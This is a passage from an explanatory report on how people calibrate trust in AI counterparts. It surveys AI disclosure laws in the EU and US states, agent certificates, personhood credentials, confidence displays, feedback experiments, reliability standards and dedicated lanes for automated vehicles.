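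"AI" labels may produce a weaker version of this effect, because they give people less information about the thing they mark. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024), an "AI-generated" label lowered people's belief in a headline about a third as much as a "false" label did, whether the headline was true or false. These results may not carry over to counterparts, since nobody has to decide whether a headline will keep a promise. But the finding that players treated an unknown partner as human suggests that people already give unlabeled counterparts the benefit of the doubt.

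### The law in December 2026

How much people can infer from a missing label therefore depends on how many AI systems must carry one. The broadest rule is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act. Companies that put an AI system on the EU market must design it so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI, no later than their first interaction. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed other deadlines in the Act but not this one, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Other parts of Article 50 cover AI-generated content, deep fakes and systems that read emotions.

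The rule has two exceptions. One applies when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that she is dealing with an AI. The other applies to systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, although a police chatbot that takes reports from the public must still identify itself.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the first exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot that customers might mistake for a person. Calling the system an "assistant" or disclosing that it is an AI only in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings such as health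 advice and complaints handling. The system must also identify itself as an AI when someone asks. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under this rule, Daniel would have had to tell the radio host at the start of the call that it was an AI. Tom, the shop worker who sends customers AI-drafted replies, would not have to mention the AI as long as he properly reviews the drafts. According to the guidelines, one purpose of the rule is to help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. But a company can comply without telling anyone how often its system is wrong.

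The US has no equivalent federal rule. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), the general federal ban on deceptive business practices requires businesses to disclose a chatbot only when customers would not expect one and knowing about it would probably affect what they do. Several states have stricter rules.

| Law | Who must receive the information | When |
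|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Anyone dealing directly with an AI, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction |
| Maine | Consumers who might take the bot for a human | No set time |
| New Jersey | People the bot deals with in selling or advertising goods or real estate | At the start |
| California, bot law | People online whom the bot's user means to deceive, to make a sale or sway a vote | No set time |
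| Utah | Consumers who clearly ask | On request |
| Utah, licensed professions | Clients in high-risk dealings, such as health or legal advice | At the start |
| Companion-chatbot laws in 12 states | Users of the chatbot | Varies; in some states, at the start and every three hours |

California's bot law is weaker than it looks, because a prosecutor has to prove that someone meant to deceive. It also covers only online communication, so it may not apply to a telephone call like Daniel's. A bill to widen it stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025). Maine requires no proof that anyone was misled. Utah's rule for ordinary sales helps only customers who are suspicious enough to ask whether they are dealing with an AI, and most of the people who messaged an AI for a week in Gressel and colleagues' study were not that suspicious.

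Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The replacement starts in January 2027. It dropped the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, according to an analysis by the law firm Littler cited in Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*.

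Companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with the user, face the most new rules. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require disclosure. It lists those of New York, California and Hawaii as in force and the other nine as starting in 2027, but Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* gives October 2026 for Connecticut's. All but Hawaii's exempt chatbots that companies use for business purposes, so those 11 laws do little for someone disputing a refund with a company's chatbot. In October 2026 New York also banned chatbots that pretend to be human to children, effective 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

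These state laws may not last. Privacy campaigners have been fighting federal attempts to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For now, an American who hears no AI label has much less reason than a European to conclude that she is talking to a person.

### How an AI agent could prove whose it is

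A dishonest caller can omit a spoken label or lie, but cryptography can make some claims checkable. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. This could include who runs the system, its safety certificates, any incidents it has caused and whom to contact if it misbehaves.

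Suppose an AI agent emails a hotel to book a room. Before the agent starts work, the company that runs it issues a digital certificate that states which system the agent is and whom it acts for. The company signs the certificate with a secret key. The hotel's software checks the signature against the company's published key, which can verify signatures but not create them. It then sends the agent a random number to sign, so an impostor with only a copy of the certificate will fail. Finally, it checks a public list of cancelled certificates. If the agent starts making false bookings, the company adds the agent's certificate to that list, and every hotel that checks the list will turn the agent away.

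The European Commission's guidelines call for agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, in a verifiable form where feasible. The guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets, which hold official electronic documents, could also store an agent's credentials.

A valid certificate proves that a named company vouches for the agent, but not that the company is honest about which model is running. Some resellers of AI access already swap models in secret. The certificate is still more useful than the word "AI", because the hotel can keep a record for each company's agent and will know whom to pursue over an unpaid bill. But agents with something to hide won't carry one, so a counterpart without a certificate could be a person or a rogue agent.

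### How a person could prove she is not an AI

Labelling some true headlines stopped readers from taking a missing label as a sign of accuracy. Labelling people might likewise stop users from assuming that an unlabelled counterpart is human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), written by a group from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, describes one way to do this. The credential shows a website that its holder is a real person without revealing which person. It relies on AI being unable to visit an office in person or forge a sound cryptographic proof.

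For a woman joining a dating site, it could work like this:

1. She goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and proves that she is a person who does not already have one of its credentials. She might show a passport or have her iris scanned.
2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public one. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid holders.
3. When the dating site asks, her phone proves that it holds a secret key matching some entry on the list. The method, called a zero-knowledge proof, doesn't reveal which entry.
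4. Her phone also generates a pseudonym for that site. It is the same on every visit, so she can't open a second account or return after a ban. On other sites it is different, so they cannot compare notes about her.
5. If she loses the phone, the issuer removes the old key from the list and adds a new one. Credentials also expire, and she has to renew hers from time to time.

The credential works as a defence against AI because each person can have only one. Someone who wants to run 10,000 fake profiles needs credentials from 10,000 people. If each person rents theirs out for $20, the fraudster pays $200,000 before earning anything. The credential doesn't show that its holder is honest, and it would not stop a romance scammer who uses only one profile.

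### Stolen, lent and missing credentials

A thief who unlocks a phone holding someone's credential could pass as a verified human until the owner reports it. Expiry dates and fingerprint locks reduce the risk, and the issuer can require people to renew in person. None of this stops people from selling their credentials, because a seller can renew the credential and return it to the buyer. The proponents' main answer is to cap each credential at one account per site, so each sale gives the buyer only one account there, which the site can ban.

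Lending a credential to an AI is harder to prevent, because the holder may see nothing wrong with it. A dating site user could have an AI write all her messages while the site certifies that she is human. Many people probably would, since players in Dvorak and colleagues' games handed ChatGPT 41 per cent of their decisions when the other player could not tell. Adler and colleagues treat open delegation as a use for the credential, since it could show that an AI agent acts for a real person and limit each person to one agent. That would help a hotel, which mainly wants someone to be responsible for the booking. But the user's match on the dating site wants to know who is writing, which the credential doesn't show.

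Privacy depends on how well the issuer builds the system. In the proposed design, the issuer and the websites cannot trace someone's activity through the credential, even if they share all their records, but they might still recognise the person by internet address or writing style. A government that is the only issuer could also refuse credentials to its critics. The proponents therefore want several competing issuers, but this would weaken the protection against fakes, because someone who enrols with five issuers can hold five accounts on any site that accepts them all.

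People without a credential are most at risk of being mistaken for AI. They may have no passport or smartphone, or may not want a company to scan their eyes. Adler and colleagues recommend that issuers accept different kinds of proof and that sites keep other ways to gain access. These measures would let more people take part, but they would not remove the suspicion. Suppose a site has as many AI accounts as human ones, and that 80 per cent of the humans and none of the AIs have credentials. Only one in six accounts without a credential would then be human. Users who ignore all these accounts will usually be ignoring an AI, but the people behind the rest will be treated the way call-centre workers already are by customers who mistake them for machines.

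## Keeping reliance accurate without relying on labels

Even a person who knows that her counterpart is an AI may not know how often it keeps its promises. Some remedies address that gap directly and would help whether or not she could tell the counterpart's type. A company can show her how reliable a particular promise is, or tell her afterwards whether it was kept. A regulator can stop unreliable counterparts from operating. Road authorities and designers can also arrange things so that her existing expectations are correct.

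### Showing how reliable a counterpart is now

Without a label, the woman in the valuer example can judge a caller's promise only by the average reliability of all callers. A confidence display gives her a separate figure for each promise, so she can rely on some of a caller's promises and turn down others.

Suppose an AI caller keeps 95 per cent of its promises when the valuers' diary is half empty and 55 per cent when it is nearly full. The two situations are equally common, so it keeps 75 per cent overall. Her threshold is 80 per cent, so without a display she should turn down every offer. If the caller states the right figure each time, she can accept only the offers made when the diary is half empty and gain 0.375 per call on average.

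Now suppose the caller is overconfident and says 85 per cent when the true figure is 55. Both stated figures are above her threshold, so she accepts every offer and loses 0.25 per call, which leaves her worse off than if she had no display. A caller that said "75 per cent" every time would be accurate on average but wouldn't help her choose between offers.

People don't always act on an accurate display. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people search a simulated road for potholes with a drone. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent after a storm began. The researchers told participants that people were right about 75 per cent of the time. An on-screen indicator always showed the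 drone's current reliability.

Participants who had only this indicator manually inspected 15 per cent of checkpoints before the storm and 22 per cent during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Other groups also received a prompt if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The most effective prompt was the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." In that group, manual inspection rose from 17 to 63 per cent. A warning sign, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had smaller effects.

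During the storm, the group with the written prompt got 72 per cent of inspections right, compared with 60 per cent for the group with only the indicator. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups, but the improvement is about what one would expect from more manual inspection. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86 per cent of the time, so inspecting 63 per cent of checkpoints by hand instead of 22 per cent should raise overall accuracy from about 58 to 73 per cent. The lack of significance is probably due to the small groups, which had only 18 to 29 members each, rather than to an ineffective prompt.

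The prompts worked because the software had exact information about the drone's reliability. A real drone would have to detect when fog had made its own assessments unreliable. Constantly monitoring such prompts also adds to people's workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, which describes a later method called Pred-RC. It predicts how likely someone is to rely on a machine with and without a confidence cue, then decides whether to show the cue.

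### Learning to correct a misleading display

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if it is overconfident in a consistent way. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people moving dots for one second, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

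| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The experiment's settings imply that when the overconfident AI displayed 70 per cent confidence, it was right only about a quarter of the time. Li and Steyvers's estimates of participants' starting beliefs suggest that a typical participant would at first have given it about a 77 per cent chance of being right. Most people corrected for the difference within 50 rounds. The reversed display was much harder to learn. In that group, 44 per cent never learned it, compared with less than 15 per cent in the other groups. Those who didn't learn it seem to have struggled to give up the idea that a confident adviser is more likely to be right.

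Few people get quick feedback 50 times in a row on whether an AI was right. The correction users learn also becomes an error if the developer fixes the display. Someone who has learned to treat "70 per cent" as a bad sign will rely too little on an updated system whose figure is accurate.

Some researchers have tried displaying confidence figures chosen to improve people's decisions rather than to be accurate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) started with a well-calibrated model and adjusted its output using prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities and losses. The adjustment improved people's decisions. The paper also cites earlier work in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved the joint accuracy of people and the AI. Li and Steyvers' results give reason to doubt that such gains would last, because people who see how the advice turns out may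 learn to correct for the adjustment.

Displays can also affect how people feel more than what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the AI was right made less difference to their confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, although the effect of that confidence varied with the quality of the AI's explanation.

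A track record is another signal of reliability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8 per cent of the time. If the AI did as well in the experiment as its record suggested, they would have done far better by always following it. Participants who were surer of their own answers were less likely to switch. Explanations then made participants more confident but no more accurate.

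A firm that profits when customers rely on its AI has a reason to exaggerate the AI's confidence, just as it has a reason to hide that it is using AI. An independent organisation could keep the AI's track record, but the record would go out of date whenever the firm changed the model without changing its name. Reliability signals also take time to read, so they suit someone booking a hotel or a military analyst with a few minutes to decide, but not a pedestrian about to cross the road.

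### Telling people afterwards who acted

Attributable feedback tells a person which counterpart acted and what the outcome was. Suppose an estate agency messages the woman a week after each call to say whether a person or an AI phoned her, and whether a valuer came. She still can't tell whether the next caller is a person or an AI, but she no longer blames people for AI callers' failures. She also learns how the proportion of AI callers is changing. If humans keep 95 per cent of their promises and AI callers keep 70 per cent, and the messages show that 70 per cent of recent callers were AI, she can work out that pooled reliability is 77.5 per cent. That is below her threshold, so she can stop relying on callers without waiting for more missed appointments.

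In the decision model, this corrects her estimate of each type's reliability and shortens the lag in her trust. It doesn't make the calls more reliable or identify which callers she should believe.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The AI argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. For the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how much participants then relied on the AI.

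When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an AI 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right until then, and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the AI that had been right 38 per cent of the time and the one that had been wrong 48 per cent of the time. People apparently could not tell from the arguments alone which AI had been misleading them.

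Reliance in these experiments began high and fell when the AI turned out to be wrong, so feedback mostly worked by exposing bad advisers. It worked quickly, but the contrast between the advisers was extreme. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants, the results did not clearly separate the AI that was right half the time from the one that was always wrong. Differences outside experiments are often smaller than that. A caller who keeps 75 per cent of her promises has about a one-in-three chance of keeping four in a row, so after four calls she could easily look as reliable as one who keeps 95 per cent.

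A good record can also make people easier to mislead. In the same experiment, 24 people whose AI had been right four times then heard it argue for a false answer. Their confidence moved towards that answer by an average of 46 points, about the same as the average shift across all final conversations with a previously helpful AI. They had learned that the AI was reliable, but this did not help them notice when it was wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, feedback can reduce reliance loss without reducing discrimination loss.

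People also do not rely equally on AI and human advisers with the same record. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent, and a good record increased reliance more for the AI advisers. This may be because the AI advisers argued better rather than because participants preferred machines.

### How fast beliefs move, and whether they stay there

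People often do not change their stated beliefs about an AI's accuracy after feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 rounds, they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether the answer was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3 per cent of rounds.

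Biswas and colleagues compared people's ratings with a Bayesian benchmark, which shows how far each result should shift a belief. Overall, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark, but when people did change a rating, they changed it by about the right amount. They were more likely to change it when a result was further from what they expected.

People who leave their rating unchanged may be less stubborn than they seem. Suppose someone thinks an AI is 80 per cent reliable and is about as sure of that as if she had seen ten results. One more success should raise her estimate by less than 2 points, so she could reasonably leave the slider where it is. One failure should lower it by about 7 points. Biswas and colleagues warn that people might leave a rating unchanged despite a small change in belief, so the 67.3 per cent figure doesn't show that people learned nothing in those rounds.

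It is much less clear whether the learning lasts. Li and Steyvers' experiment took a median of nine minutes, and Jones and colleagues' participants had five conversations. Neither result shows what people would do a month later, or after the AI had changed.

Trust in a robot can also recover before the robot becomes more reliable. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured people's trust nine times around a robot's failure, with 19 people in each group. Trust fell after the failure and then began to recover. By the end, it averaged 7.89 in the group that heard an explanation from the robot and 6.21 in the group that did not. An explanation that restores trust without the robot becoming less likely to fail would encourage over-reliance.

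### Practising with failures

Training can show people failures they would rarely meet in ordinary use. The failures have to vary, because someone who practises with only one kind may not recognise another. For example, Patriot crews trained mostly against ballistic missiles but then had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly. Similarly, a customer-service trainee who has seen a chatbot invent a policy may still not check whether it has applied a real policy to the wrong customer.

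Training can also give people the wrong idea of how common failures are. If a system fails in 10 of 40 training cases but only once in 1,000 real ones, a trainee who learns the training rate will distrust it far too much. Instructors can reduce this risk by stating the real rate and teaching the conditions that make failure likely, such as a storm or an out-of-date database. Experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Li and Steyvers support giving feedback, but neither compared varied failures with repeated examples of the same one. The case for varied training therefore rests mainly on reasoning, and the Patriot crews' later training is discouraging because it did not stop similar errors.

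Feedback and training suit people who meet the same kinds of counterpart repeatedly, such as regular call-centre customers, drone operators and traders. They do little for someone who sells a house once a decade. Feedback is also limited on the road, where a driver usually learns only whether the other car braked, and the first serious failure may injure her.

### Raising the weakest type above the threshold

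A minimum standard changes how reliable callers are. In the original valuer example, AI callers keep 95 per cent of their promises, human callers keep 75 per cent, and the woman's threshold for relying on a caller is 80 per cent. Suppose a regulator requires every firm to keep at least 82 per cent, and the human callers improve to exactly that. Relying on a human caller is now worth 0.10 to her on average (0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 4), whereas before it was worth −0.25. She should now rely on every caller, whatever the mix of AI and human callers, so knowing a caller's type no longer changes her decision.

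The standard also earns her more than perfect labels would. When a quarter of callers are AI, she earns 0.2625 per call with the standard alone and 0.1875 with labels alone. The standard earns more because it makes the human callers worth relying on, while labels only help her avoid them.

This works only for decisions with a threshold below 82 per cent. In the higher-stakes version of the example, where the threshold is 90 per cent, who was calling would matter again. A standard high enough for the highest stakes may also be so expensive to meet that firms stop offering the service.

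Companies can sometimes be held responsible when their agents are unreliable. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal made the airline cover some of the loss caused by its chatbot's false promise. A rule that firms must honour whatever their agents tell customers would go further, because customers could then rely on a statement without asking whether a person or an AI had made it.

### "Competent and attentive" drivers

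China has made this idea a product rule for vehicles. GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, covers cars, buses and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, according to USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). Regulators released it on 4 August 2026 and expect it to take effect on 1 July 2027.

The June draft required a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and attentive driver" and to pose no unreasonable risk to its users or other road users, according to Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (2026). Companies would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than point to the distance their cars had covered. If the person in a Level 3 car failed to take over when asked, the system would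 have to bring the car to a safe stop.

China's final standard for autonomous vehicles requires simulation, closed-course tests and trials on real roads, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026). Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Manufacturers must also tell users what the system can't do, but drivers of nearby cars don't get that information.

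The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar human benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at improving road safety in Great Britain through their use. Both countries therefore ask for better than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

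The UK's test of overall road safety could be met even if automated cars made one group, such as road workers, less safe. The Chinese draft's ban on unreasonable risk could rule this out, depending on how regulators interpret "unreasonable". Neither benchmark raises the standard of human driving. If human drivers are less reliable than automated cars, as Waymo's injury figures suggest for city streets, a standard for automated cars alone cannot bring every driver above a pedestrian's threshold.

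### How an average can hide a shared failure

A system can meet a standard for average reliability and still fail everyone at once. Suppose an AI caller normally keeps 90 per cent of its promises, but on one day in 12 a scheduling fault makes every copy break all of them. Its average of 82.5 per cent passes the 82 per cent standard, but everyone who relies on it on the day of the fault wastes an afternoon.

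Testing may not reveal the fault. A regulator who makes 1,000 test calls on one random day has an 11 in 12 chance of missing it and finding the system about 90 per cent reliable. If the fault occurred on one day in 100, even tests on 30 separate days would miss it about 74 per cent of the time.

Regulators could set minimum reliability both on average and for particular conditions, such as construction zones or failed traffic signals. A safety case, in which a company explains how its system handles each condition, could help, but it would cover only the conditions the company thought of. Regulators would therefore also need prompt reports of failures and the power to stop every copy of a system, much as an exchange can pause trading without knowing who is behind each order.

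### Giving automated cars their own lane

Giving automated cars and human drivers separate lanes would remove the problem within each lane, because knowing a counterpart's type has no value when everyone is the same type. Drivers would still have to deal with the other type where the lanes meet.

Dedicating a lane too early also wastes road space. If a tenth of the vehicles on a three-lane motorway are automated and have one lane to themselves, each remaining lane must carry 35 per cent more traffic. In *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021) cite research suggesting that such a lane becomes worthwhile only when about 30 to 50 per cent of vehicles are automated, by which time much of the transition has already happened.

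Drivers can also pick up habits from the cars in the next lane. Razmi Rad and colleagues had 51 people drive in a simulator with only human-driven cars, with automated cars mixed into every lane, and with automated cars confined to the left lane. The automated cars made up 43 per cent of traffic in the two drives that included them, and they travelled in platoons, small groups of cars only 0.3 seconds apart.

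When driving beside a lane dedicated to automated cars, participants followed the car in front 0.128 seconds more closely than when every car was human-driven, or about 3.6 metres closer at 100 km/h. They spent 43 per cent of their following time 1.5 seconds or less behind the car in front, up from 36 per cent, and accepted gaps up to 12.7 per cent shorter when joining the motorway. Their following distance did not clearly change when the automated cars were mixed into every lane.

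The drive with only human-driven cars always came first, so some of the change could reflect people getting used to the simulator. But the order of the other two drives was random, and close following was more common beside the dedicated lane than in the mixed traffic. Razmi Rad and colleagues think putting the platoons in one lane made them more noticeable and people imitated them. These drivers lacked the faster reactions and car-to-car communication that let automated cars keep such short gaps.

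A barrier might keep drivers from following the car ahead more closely when they drive beside platoons. Razmi Rad and colleagues describe a simulator study by Schoenmakers and colleagues in which drivers left shorter gaps beside a dedicated lane with painted markings, but only slightly shorter gaps when a barrier partly hid the platoons. Barriers are expensive, and crashes are more common near where they begin.

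Later evidence suggests that the platoons' driving may matter more than the lane. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, 63 people drove with one of three dedicated-lane layouts or no dedicated lane, and the layout had no detectable effect on following gaps. The paper gives the automated trucks' target gap as 3 seconds, so participants would have had no close following to imitate. However, the study had only about half the planned number of drivers, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect.

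It also explains why drivers kept short gaps less often as automated trucks became more common. Drivers left more room behind trucks than behind cars, and the share of their following time spent behind trucks rose from 8 per cent when trucks were fewest to 48 per cent when they were most common. The gaps they left behind each type of vehicle hardly changed. A traffic average can therefore shift because the mix of vehicles has changed, even when people drive the same way.

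### Habits that outlast the automated lane

A driver who leaves the platoon lane and takes the wheel may keep following too closely. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested this with 28 people in a simulator. Participants drove manually, then sat in an automated car that followed another car with a gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, then drove manually again. They followed more closely after automation than before, especially after the 0.5-second gap.

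The drivers seemed unaware of the change. Whether they had watched the road or played a touchscreen game during automated driving made no apparent difference. Practice may explain some of the overall change, because all the manual driving before automation came at the start. But it is a poor explanation for the larger effect of the shorter gap, because the researchers balanced the order of the two gaps.

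The risk is less clear for people who only drive beside platoons. Razmi Rad and colleagues report that in an experiment by Gouy and colleagues, drivers kept shorter gaps next to platoons whose trucks were 0.3 seconds apart, but the effect did not carry over to a drive beside platoons with 1.4-second gaps. A longer gap between automated vehicles would reduce both risks, but it would also use up some of the road space that platoons are meant to save.

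*The impact of the presence and utilization policy* (2024) found a similar trade-off among people who drove themselves in dedicated lanes. They followed more closely and merged into smaller gaps, which could let the lane carry more traffic but also cause more collisions.

Separation is easier in customer service, where a company can run one queue for AI agents and another for people, and let customers choose. This works only if the queues stay separate. On Taobao, workers took over most of the AI's chats, so an AI-only queue would have failed many customers, and passing them to people would have made it a mixed queue again. AI-drafted replies in the human queue would blur the distinction further.

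Markets and battlefields are harder to divide between humans and AI. A market for human traders only would need some way to keep programs out, and an opposing force has no reason to respect such a division.

### Behaving as people expect

An automated car that follows local conventions doesn't need to be kept separate from human-driven cars. If it slows for pedestrians and sets off from a stop sign much as local drivers do, people can apply what they learned from those drivers without knowing who is driving. In the model, this narrows the difference between types in the behavior a person relies on, so mistaking one type for the other does little harm.

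Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, reviewed driving software that predicts how nearby drivers will respond and plans around them. Most developers test this software with simulated drivers or a handful of real ones, and measure things like speed and safety margins. Scarì and colleagues propose also measuring whether human drivers find the automated car safe and predictable, how much effort they need to deal with it, and whether both cars complete the manoeuvre. They tried this in a simulated motorway merge, using merges between two human drivers for comparison, and found differences in drivers' experience that performance measures alone would have missed.

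Drivers can react differently to automated cars even when those cars behave predictably. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022) had 18 people drive among black cars, which they knew were human-driven, and red cars, which they knew were automated. The automated cars were slower and changed lanes less. Participants' average time gap fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds when they joined from a ramp among automated cars, but rose from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds when they started on the main road. In each setting, some individuals shortened their gaps and others lengthened them. The averages are unreliable with so few participants.

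A self-driving car that copied local drivers exactly might speed, follow too closely or roll through stop signs. Designers would do better to copy only the signals people depend on, such as slowing early to give way.

Imitation can also hide differences that matter in rare situations. The more an automated car drives like a person at ordinary junctions, the more a police officer may expect it to understand a hand signal. An AI customer-service agent that chats like an experienced employee may lead customers to assume it can make exceptions. Conventional behaviour is therefore a good substitute for a label only where the counterpart can do what people expect from that behaviour.

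| Remedy | What it needs | Best evidence | Main failure | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability signals | Accurate figures for each task, and time to read them | Okamura and Yamada: a written prompt raised manual inspection to 63%, against 22% with an indicator alone | Overconfident figures cause over-reliance | Customer service, military decision aids |
| Attributable feedback and training | Known outcomes, linked to whoever acted | Jones and colleagues: with feedback, people followed an AI that had been right before 67% of the time, and one that had been wrong before 21% | Too slow for rare encounters and rare failures | Repeated service, trading, operator training |
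| Minimum standards | Tests in specific conditions, and enforcement | The decision model; no trial of the new driving rules yet | A good average hides shared failures | Roads, customer service |
| Separation | Enough traffic of each type, and safe crossing points | Razmi Rad and colleagues: drivers beside platoons followed 0.128 seconds closer, a warning about side effects | People copy the other lane or carry habits out of it | Motorways, service queues |
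| Predictable behaviour | Conventions that the AI can honour | Scarì and colleagues: a method for testing it, with one merging study | People expect human abilities in unusual situations | Junctions, merging, routine service |
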